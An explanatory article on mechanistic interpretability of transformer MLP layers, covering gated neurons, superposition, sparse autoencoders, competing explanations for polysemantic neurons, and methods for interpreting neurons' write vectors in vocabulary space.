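# Polysemantic MLP Neurons and Superposition: Why Decoding a Layer's Inputs and Outputs Does Not Explain Its Computation

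## What an MLP layer does and what it means to decode it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). That paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and activations. It made progress on small models built from attention alone but reported much less success with MLPs. Researchers have since learned to translate the vectors that enter and leave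 an MLP into lists of recognisable properties, but how the MLP computes one from the other is much less clear.

### The residual stream and the layer

Interpretability researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each block updates it by addition:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

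After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. No layer overwrites the stream. A layer "reads" by taking weighted sums of the stream's entries and "writes" by adding a vector to it, so it can remove something only by adding the negative. (Models also rescale the stream before each read; the formulas below leave that step out.)

The classic MLP takes the stream vector x and computes its output y in three steps:

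y = W_out σ(W_in x + b)

The matrix W_in turns x into a longer list of numbers, σ transforms each number on its own, and W_out brings the result back to the width of the stream. The nonlinear function σ might be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, or GELU, a smooth relative of it. Each position in the longer list is one neuron, and the same formula can be written neuron by neuron:

a_i = σ(r_i · x + b_i)

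y = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + a_n w_n

Here r_i is the neuron's read vector (a row of W_in), a_i is its activation, and w_i is its write vector (a column of W_out). The layer's output is therefore a sum of fixed write vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation, and the input changes only the activations.

The nonlinearity σ makes the layer more than a change of coordinates. Let x have two entries, each 1 if some property is present and 0 if it is absent. A ReLU neuron with read vector (1, 1) and bias −1 has activation 1 when both properties are present and 0 otherwise. It computes a logical AND, which no linear map can do. Without σ, the two matrices would reduce to one, and each input would affect the output independently of the others.

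### Gated neurons

Most current models use a variant that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in place of the classic layer. Each neuron takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them:

g_i = w_gate,i · x  and  u_i = w_up,i · x

a_i = σ(g_i) u_i

The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the comparison fair. The gated version with the Swish nonlinearity, known as SwiGLU, lowered held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement, attributing it to "divine benevolence". Gated layers have since largely replaced ReLU and GELU layers, and SwiGLU is the most common kind (*Prox*, 2026). Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), for example, has 52 layers, each with 19,968 SwiGLU neurons that read from a stream 6,656 numbers wide.

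A ReLU neuron either adds its write vector or adds nothing, because its activation is never negative. A gated neuron can also subtract its write vector, because u_i can have either sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate vector detects that a verb should come next and whose other read vector detects the word *review*. If a verb should come next, the neuron adds its write vector when the stream favours *review* and subtracts it when the stream disfavours that word.

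This makes "the read vector" of a gated neuron ambiguous, though less so when the neuron is strongly active. For large positive g_i, Swish is close to the identity, and the activation is roughly the product

g_i u_i = ¼ [(u_i + g_i)² − (u_i − g_i)²]

A large positive activation therefore requires a stream vector along the sum of the two read vectors, and a large negative one requires a stream vector along their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) accordingly treats each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, each with a single read direction. The neuron's activation still means the value after the multiplication. Multiplying that value by the neuron's write vector gives the neuron's whole contribution to the output. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the same convention.

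### Features, neurons and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents or uses, such as the text being in Korean or the current word naming a city. This definition is loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three others. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second includes only properties that people understand, which would exclude, for instance, a chemical regularity that a protein model had found but chemists had not. They tentatively chose the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it was slightly circular.

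The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths f_1 and f_2, the activation vector contains f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2, where d_1 and d_2 are their directions. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The assumption is only that features combine linearly to form the vector, so the network can still compute the features themselves from the text in a highly nonlinear way.

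In the residual stream, there is no reason to look for features along the coordinate axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to compensate, and get a model with identical behaviour and completely different coordinates. The MLP's hidden layer does not allow this, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neuron axes therefore form what researchers call a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, stress that this holds for the hidden activations but not for the MLP's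 output, which W_out has already mixed back into the stream's arbitrary coordinates.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If we know only that this neuron is active, we know little about what the model has detected.

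A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five rarely active features in two dimensions, and it arranged them as the corners of a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, readings along its two neighbours give 0.31, and readings along the other two are negative. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes all of these unwanted readings, called interference, so the scheme works as long as features appear one at a time. If two non-neighbouring features appear together, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent feature between them is 0.62. The ReLU then removes the readings for both active features and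 passes a signal for the absent one. Superposition is therefore useful only when such collisions are rare. Real activation spaces have room for far more features than a plane does, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the dimension.

Polysemanticity, which is easy to confuse with superposition, is an observation about a neuron. Superposition is a claim about how many features share a space, and it applies equally to the residual stream, which has no neurons.

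Papers in this literature often use the Jacobian of a layer, the matrix of derivatives that gives how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the AND neuron above, with activation max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1), the Jacobian is (1, 1) wherever the inputs sum to more than 1 and (0, 0) wherever they sum to less. For a whole ReLU layer, it is the sum of the outer products of each neuron's write and read vectors, taken over the neurons active on that input. A Jacobian is a linear description of the layer that is accurate near one input, and it changes when the input moves far enough to switch a neuron on or off.

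### How a sparse autoencoder decodes a vector

If features are directions in superposition, decoding an activation vector means finding which few directions, out of a great many, add up to it. The standard instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations collected from a model whose weights stay fixed. It has an encoder and a decoder:

s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

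x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

The vector x is the activation we want to decode. The encoder turns it into a much longer list s, whose entries are called latents. The nonlinearity φ is typically a ReLU. The decoder approximates x with x̂, a weighted sum of fixed directions, one column of W_dec per latent. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂.

That objective alone would permit a useless solution in which thousands of latents are slightly active on every token, so training needs a rule to enforce sparsity. Bricken and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. TopK instead keeps only the k largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used k = 32 in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. The standard SAEs in Google's Gemma Scope collection, which covers larger public models, have about 100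 latents active at a time, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

The directions a trained SAE learns come without labels. To label a latent, researchers gather the passages on which it is most active, have a language model propose what the passages share, and check whether that description predicts the latent's activity on other text. They usually call a latent "readable" if it does well on this kind of test, so the term describes when the latent is active. The SAE's reconstruction x̂ is also never exact, and the remainder x − x̂ has no description.

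Researchers can train an SAE on an MLP's input, output, or hidden activations. Latents at the input describe what information is available to the layer, while latents at the output describe what the layer adds to the stream, as with the MLP dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* (2024). (A transcoder instead predicts the output from the input and so stands in for the layer.) Bricken and colleagues chose the hidden activations, which are closest to the computation. The effect of a hidden direction on the output is easy to calculate because only the linear map W_out comes afterwards. How that direction arises from the input is harder to explain, because the SAE is trained on activations after σ has acted. It can help identify a pattern across the neurons that means "Korean text" without showing how the read vectors and the nonlinearity produced that pattern from the stream.

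### In what sense the middle is a bottleneck

An MLP's hidden layer is usually wider than the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives four times the stream's width as typical, and the ungated model in Shazeer's experiments has this ratio, with 3,072 neurons and a stream of 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) therefore call the residual stream a "bottleneck". Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per stream dimension have already written to the stream, and about 100 more have yet to read from it.

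The hidden layer has few neurons relative to the number of features it seems to represent. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on their model's 512 neurons. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so the largest figure doesn't show how many features the layer has. But they also examined a dictionary of 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron, in detail and judged its typical latent interpretable.

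All of an MLP layer's nonlinear computation happens in its neurons. At each token position, a layer with 512 neurons applies σ 512 times, each time to a single number, and everything before and after is matrix multiplication. A gated layer likewise has one gating multiplication per neuron. If a layer computes thousands of ANDs and other conditional functions with a few hundred such operations, the functions must share neurons, and no neuron's activation is specific to any one of them.

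### What reading both ends leaves open

Suppose, then, that SAEs at both ends of a layer work perfectly. On a prompt about Dallas, the input latents include "Dallas" and "a question about a US state", and the output latents include "Texas". These two lists are equally compatible with a layer that looks up the state a city is in, a layer that has memorised this one pair, and a layer in which "Texas" depends on "Dallas" alone and the question plays no part. Farnik and colleagues note that SAEs are designed to disentangle the representation of concepts, and that nothing in their training objective concerns the computation performed on them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note from Anthropic, argues that even a perfect set of features would still pass through the narrow residual stream, so the weights connecting one feature to another would include large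 ones that serve no purpose on real text.

A case small enough to check by hand shows why more observation of the two ends may not settle the matter. Here are two ReLU layers with one input and one output:

A: y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

B: y = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

Layers A and B both return the absolute value of x for every x between −1 and 1, so even a perfect description of their inputs and outputs in that range would be the same for both. But their neurons do different things, and at x = −2 layer A returns 2 while layer B returns 1. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, most of which probably serve several functions at once. Decoding the inputs and outputs of such a layer doesn't show which of many possible computations connects them, so we still don't know what the layer will do on inputs nobody has tried.

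## Why one neuron responds to several unrelated patterns

In the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, neuron 489 responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers found it while looking for a neuron that detects Arabic script, as one of their SAE latents already did. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active. Neuron 489 was the closest match among the model's 512 neurons, but Arabic made up only a small fraction of the text that activated it. The latent's direction combines many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest coefficients are negative. The layer's activations as a whole therefore distinguish Arabic from other languages, although no single neuron seems to.

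The neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text has no unifying theme, not even one as broad as "not English", so a list describes it better than a phrase. *NeuronScope* (2026) tests this idea with a system of language-model agents that sorts the texts that strongly activate a neuron into distinct patterns and describes each one. In three open models, these descriptions predicted the neurons' activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

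A better description of the patterns still does not explain why they share a neuron. The reason matters for decomposing the layer, because under some explanations every pattern can be recovered from the neurons taken together, while under others the model never distinguishes between the patterns.

### Superposition in a toy model

The explanation that most researchers start from is superposition. The toy model that arranges five features in a pentagon is a small autoencoder with a single weight matrix. Elhage and colleagues fed it a list x of n feature strengths, which it had to squeeze into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore:

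h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i in the smaller space, and Wᵀ takes readings along the same directions. Each entry of WᵀW is therefore the inner product of two feature directions. The diagonal entries give how much of each feature survives, and the rest give the interference. Each feature strength is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

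L = Σ I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i, a stand-in for how much a real model would lose by getting that feature wrong.

One experiment trained a model to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the model gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. When the researchers made the features sparser, the model began to store extra features in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions. The less important features began sharing dimensions first. At higher sparsity even the most important ones shared, and other arrangements replaced the pairs. A version without the ReLU represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

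If only one feature of an antipodal pair is active, the reading for its partner is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, as in the pentagon. Errors arise only when both features are active. With 20 features that are each active 1% of the time, two or more are active together on 1.7% of inputs.

Three equally important features in two dimensions show the whole progression. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, each is active with probability p independently of the others, and there is no bias. The model could give two features an axis each and drop the third. The squared error is then 1 whenever the third feature is active, or p on average. The model could instead put two features in opposite directions on one axis, as an antipodal pair, and give the third feature the other axis. When both members of the pair are active, they cancel and the model reconstructs both as 0, so the squared error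 is 2, or 2p² on average.

It could also place the three directions 120 degrees apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as a worked example. A single active feature gives readings of 1, −½ and −½, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so recovery is exact. Two active features give ½, ½ and −1, so both are recovered at half strength, for a squared error of ½. Three active features cancel, giving the same readings as no active features, for a squared error of 3. The average squared error is 3p²(1 − p) × ½ + 3p³, or 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

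| Chance that a feature is active | Drop one feature | One pair, one alone | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | **0.600** | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | **0.320** | 0.336 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.020 | **0.0165** |

Dropping a feature has the lowest error when p is above one half, the pair when p is between one third and one half, and the triangle when p is below one third. (A bias would shift these thresholds, because it lets the model output the average value of a dropped feature.) The order is the same as in the trained model.

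Shi and colleagues show that for an antipodal pair of such features, no linear readout explains more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. A linear probe can therefore miss much of a feature that the layer stores quite well.

Training tends to jump between arrangements instead of sliding from one to the next. Elhage and colleagues measured this by assigning each feature a dimensionality, its share of a dimension:

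D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the feature's direction, Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. In the triangle, D_i is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. Across a range of sparsities, the D_i values of trained features clustered at a few fractions: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for antipodal pairs and ⅖ for pentagons.

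*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the same quantity as a limited total that the model divides among its features. In its simplified model, the most important features get a full dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between may share. Whether they share depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Sharing helps only if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that is usually 0 and is +1 or −1 on a fraction p of inputs has a kurtosis of 1/p, so its kurtosis is above 3 if it is active on less than a third of inputs.

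The numbers in h are not strictly neurons, because the toy model applies no nonlinearity to them. But if a layer with two neurons stores three features, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one of them. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models whose neurons do have a nonlinearity, including one that computes absolute values. These models had a mixture of dedicated and polysemantic neurons, as researchers find in real layers. Elhage and colleagues expected this mixture to carry over to large networks but were much less sure that the geometric shapes would.

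The theory predicts that in a language model, frequent, important features have their own neurons, while rare features share neurons with others that seldom occur at the same time. Neuron 489 fits this prediction well, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once. If sharing is useful, preventing it should also make the model perform worse.

### The SoLU experiment

A few months before the toy models came out, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried to prevent it. They replaced the usual activation function of the MLP with

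SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax converts a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest entries, and the multiplication goes entry by entry. Neurons in a SoLU layer therefore compete. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that sits on one neuron keeps its strength, and a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

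This made the neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers then added a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size, after the SoLU. With this change, the new models performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Members of the team measured readability by examining 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the difference was smaller, at 33% and 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no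 SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU did not account for the whole gain.

The LayerNorm can also undo SoLU's shrinking of a pattern. When no single neuron dominates, it scales the pattern back up, and later layers can read it as before. One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by hand. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blind, but it fits the idea that the model was still storing features across many neurons, in activations too small for anyone to notice. SoLU may have made some features readable while making others harder to find.

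Elhage and colleagues called the loss and recovery of performance the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over rival explanations. The evidence is circumstantial because a new activation function can hurt training for other reasons, and they had originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations. They later lost confidence in the readability measure because a neuron's strongest activations turned out to be a poor guide to its weaker ones.

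### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This makes superposition impossible, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

One explanation is that cross-entropy, the loss on which language models train, favors polysemantic neurons. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and sees four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never overlap. Each calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Under squared error, the two arrangements would have the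 same loss.

In this case the model has merged A and B, so no method of analysis could find a difference between them in its activations. In superposition, by contrast, the other neurons carry the information needed to separate the features.

A neuron can also respond to two features simply because their directions don't line up with the neuron axes. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron's activation now depends on both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Reversing the rotation recovers each one exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions and by whether a decoder can recover the features, not by how neurons respond.

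A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately discourages training from rotating features out of alignment with the neurons, but only weakly if the features are rare. In a ReLU layer, much of the damage from a misaligned pair of features occurs when both are active and partly cancel inside a neuron, and rare features are hardly ever active together. Other influences on training, including random noise, could easily outweigh this effect.

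Sometimes a neuron combines quantities because the computation uses the combination. Gated neurons, for example, multiply two numbers, u and g. Their product depends only on the squares of their sum and difference, so a ReLU layer can approximate it with some neurons that read u + g and others that read u − g. If a researcher tests the layer by varying u and g one at a time, every neuron will look polysemantic, even though there are only two quantities and the layer has plenty of room for both. Arguably, u + g and u − g are the layer's real features and the researcher was looking for the wrong ones. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar possibility for a vision neuron that responds to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars. They thought the simpler explanation was that the network had grouped unrelated things, but they could not entirely rule out that these have something in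 common that people fail to see.

It is also possible, though less likely, that features are not directions. For example, ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 joint states, enough to give every entry in a large lookup table its own code. Each neuron would be on for about half the entries, with no common theme among them, and there would be no list of feature directions to find. Constructions like this are possible in principle, but they often need extremely large or precise weights, so training is unlikely to produce them on a large scale.

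### Accidents of initialisation

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe a mechanism that can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They used an autoencoder much like the toy model above, but with at least as many neurons (m) as features (n) and an L1 penalty that encourages few neurons to be active. Training starts from random weights, so every feature begins with small connections to all the neurons. Learning to reconstruct a feature strengthens each of its connections in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens them all by the same amount. Large connections therefore grow and small ones vanish, until only the neuron that started with the strongest connection represents the feature.

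With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1/m probability of sharing the same winning neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is about n²/(2m). In half of them, the two features connect to the shared neuron with the same sign. Each then produces a false reading of the other, and training removes one of them from the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the ReLU at the output removes the false reading and the loss gives no reason to separate the features. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/(4m). *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same work, tested this formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts matched it closely. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest, where there are 16 neurons for every feature.

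The experiment depends on showing the model one feature at a time. If two features with opposite signs on a neuron were active together, they would cancel, the loss would rise, and training would tend to separate them. Most unrelated features in real text occur together very rarely, so the assumption is somewhat plausible, but this formula does not give the rate for a language model.

Accidental sharing has different consequences from sharing caused by a shortage of neurons. It should become rarer as layers get wider, even if the number of features stays the same. We should also be able to remove it without making the model worse.

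### Words with two meanings

All these explanations assume that the model treats the patterns as unrelated. A neuron that is active for both "the bank approved the loan" and "the bank of the river" may just detect the word *bank* rather than combine two concepts.

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure how often this happens. From text in which people had labelled the sense of each word, they chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distant meanings. They then paired sentences to cover all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning. For each pair, they compared the activations of the MLP neurons at the word in question, in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

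In all nine models, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, for instance, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. The authors summarise the effect as a ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − synonyms) / (same word, same meaning − unrelated words)

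Each term is the average overlap for that kind of pair. The ratio is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally and 1 if the word accounts for everything. In GPT-2 it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

Some of this is unsurprising, because two sentences containing *bank* give the model the same input token. The ratio is already 0.71 in GPT-2's raw token embeddings, before any layer has run. It is only slightly higher in the first MLP layer and falls below 0.71 in every later one. In BERT and ELECTRA, two models that read text in both directions, even the first layer's ratio is below the starting value. The shared word's influence seems to come more from the input than from the MLP layers, and to fade gradually through them.

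The confusion does affect the tools researchers use to find separate features. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE latents active on these words responded about equally to both meanings, depending on the model and layer. A dictionary four times larger did not reduce this share. One latent in GPT-2 failed to separate the meanings of 232 different words. Ait Hou and Hwa treat it as an example of a latent that encodes word form, but it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly be a detector for any particular word.

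Some apparent polysemanticity goes away after correcting for word form. Among the pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons, about 57% shared a word, though this figure covers only inputs built around words with several meanings, not text in general. Adjusting a standard polysemanticity score for word form removed the label from between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged GPT-2 neurons. The paper treats this as a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. It also notes explicitly that its results don't rule out real superposition.

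Many neurons' responses depend on context. The SoLU models had three early neurons for the word *die*, one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responded to the English word.

### Telling the explanations apart

Neuron 489 responds to Arabic, Russian and Korean text. Shared word forms can't explain this, because the three languages use different alphabets. The model also hasn't merged the languages, because the Arabic latent picks out Arabic from the same layer's activations. When Bricken and colleagues removed this latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, so the latent affects the output.

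Deciding between superposition and a rotation is harder. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles, so superposition would mean that it holds more than 512 features. The dictionary of 4,096 mostly interpretable latents suggests that it does, since even if seven in eight were duplicates or noise, the remaining 512 would fill the space. But an SAE can split one feature into several latents, and Shi and colleagues point out that neuron labels do not establish how many features a layer has or how their directions are arranged. Establishing superposition requires recovering more features than there are neurons, with a stated decoder and accuracy. The evidence from this model favours superposition but does not quite meet that standard.

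The least settled question is how much of the sharing a network needs. If a layer has more features than neurons, some sharing is unavoidable, and random initialisation may only determine which features share a neuron. SoLU's loss of performance suggests that at least part of the sharing is useful. Lecomte and colleagues called for measuring the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity in trained networks, which would show how many polysemantic neurons a model could do without.

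## How neurons write into shared directions of the residual stream

Neurons would share the space they write into even if each responded to exactly one feature. The ungated layer in Shazeer's experiments has 3,072 neurons and writes into a 768-dimensional residual stream. At most 768 of the neurons' write vectors can be linearly independent, and the rest are weighted sums of those. Different activation patterns can therefore produce the same output. The changes to the hidden activations that leave the output unchanged span at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions.

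Later layers read only the neurons' combined output, so they never receive one neuron's contribution separately.

### Overlap by chance

Suppose the write vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions. The cosine between two of them is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√768, or about 0.036. Now let a later layer take a reading along one neuron's write vector while that neuron and 100 others are active at strength 1. The neuron itself contributes 1. Each of the others contributes about 0.036, but with a random sign, so they partly cancel and their total is typically √(100/768), or about 0.36. With activations a_j of different sizes, the noise is roughly

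√(Σ a_j² / 768)

where the sum runs over the other neurons. A neuron therefore stands out if it is strongly active while most others are quiet. If all 3,071 others were active at strength 1, the noise would be twice the signal.

Training can't reduce the average overlap much, because the root-mean-square cosine between different vectors is at least 0.031 for any arrangement of 3,072 unit vectors in 768 dimensions. But training can affect which neurons overlap. Two neurons that are never active together can have similar write vectors without interfering, much as rare features can share a dimension in the toy model of superposition.

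### Sharing and cancellation

Random vectors provide a baseline for how much overlap to expect by chance. Out of 3,072 random write vectors, about 17 would have a cosine beyond ±0.1 with any given direction, and almost certainly none would be beyond ±0.2. If 20 neurons in a trained layer each have a cosine of 0.3 with some direction, training probably aligned them with it. When all 20 are active at strength 1, they add 6 along that direction, with each neuron supplying a twentieth of the total.

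Neurons that write to the same direction can also cancel each other out. Suppose that on some prompt neuron A adds 3 along the direction for "Texas", while neurons B and C add −1 and −1.5. The layer's net effect is only 0.5. Removing A would change the total to −2.5, a change six times as large as the whole layer's effect. In a gated layer, B and C could even have the same write vector as A but negative activations. We therefore can't tell much about a neuron's net effect from its write vector unless we also know its activation and what the other neurons add at the same position.

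### Projection onto the vocabulary

The most common way to interpret a write vector w is to multiply it by the model's final matrix, U, which converts the stream into token scores:

z = wU

When the neuron's activation is positive, it promotes the tokens with the highest entries in z and suppresses those with the lowest. When the activation is negative, it does the reverse. The entries measure only the neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. If the neuron writes several things at once, the top tokens may be a mix of unrelated tokens.

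A write vector with one clear meaning tends to give a few tokens extreme scores and the rest scores near the average. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution, measures this pattern. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tested the link between clear meaning and high kurtosis on write vectors that other researchers had already matched to single concepts. The median vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

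Their method, ROTATE, looks for high-kurtosis directions near a given weight vector. It searches for a vector v, of the same length as w, that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards a few extreme token scores, and the last term keeps v close to w, because the search could otherwise find directions unrelated to the neuron. The method reflects w in a plane and adjusts the plane by gradient descent. One reflection can map w to any vector of the same length, which explains why adding a second made almost no difference.

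After finding one direction, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again from w. It does this 50 times per vector and needs no text. Processing a whole layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 6.7 hours on one GPU.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has a positive activation on technical text about signs and comparisons, and a negative one on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Some channels of its write vector promote words such as *negative* and *positive*. In other channels, the distinctive tokens are the suppressed ones, including *wasn't*, *until* and *waiting*. A negative activation reverses the sign of the write vector, so the neuron promotes these suppressed words in roughly the contexts where they belong.

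To test the channels of write vectors more generally, Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a vector, scaled up the result and replaced a token's embedding with it in a prompt that leads the model to repeat what it is given. The removed channel's tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent in the model's output. Removing a different channel instead made those same tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation. The channels seem to be separable, but this test inserts the vector at the start of the model at about 400 times its natural size, so it doesn't measure what the neuron contributes to a prediction from its own layer.

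The tests on gate vectors are closer to normal operation. A language model wrote texts to match each channel's description, and the researchers checked whether these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. They did for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for directions taken from SAEs. In a smaller test, reading tokens off the raw projection, 50 at a time, succeeded only 10% of the time.

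The channels contain many tokens that are not near the top of the raw list. In a sample of 20 gate vectors, 97% of the channels' leading tokens were outside the raw projection's top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about what one would expect for tokens chosen at random. A token at that rank scores neither high nor low on the intact vector, so the case for the channels depends on the behavioural tests.

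ROTATE can also fail in several ways. Without masking, it mostly finds the same direction again. It tends toward "glitch tokens", which the model hardly saw in training and whose embeddings have extreme lengths, so the researchers exclude the known ones in advance. It also does worse away from the middle layers. Given texts that activated a neuron, a language model picked the right channel description out of five for 55% of them in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, but for only 36% in layer 8. Guessing would give 20% in both layers.

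More fundamentally, the method finds only directions aligned with the vocabulary. Some neurons regulate the model's confidence or process token positions, and these write mostly in directions that don't correspond to any particular word.

### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

A second approach compares a neuron's weights with each other. For a ReLU neuron, this takes a single cosine. If the read and write vectors are similar, the neuron strengthens what it detects, and if they are opposed, it weakens it. If they are unrelated, it adds something else. A gated neuron has two read vectors, so Gerstner and Schütze use six classes, with a cosine of 0.5 in size as the threshold for similarity:

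| Write vector compared with the up vector | Write vector also along the gate vector, in either direction | Write vector unrelated to the gate vector |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposed | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

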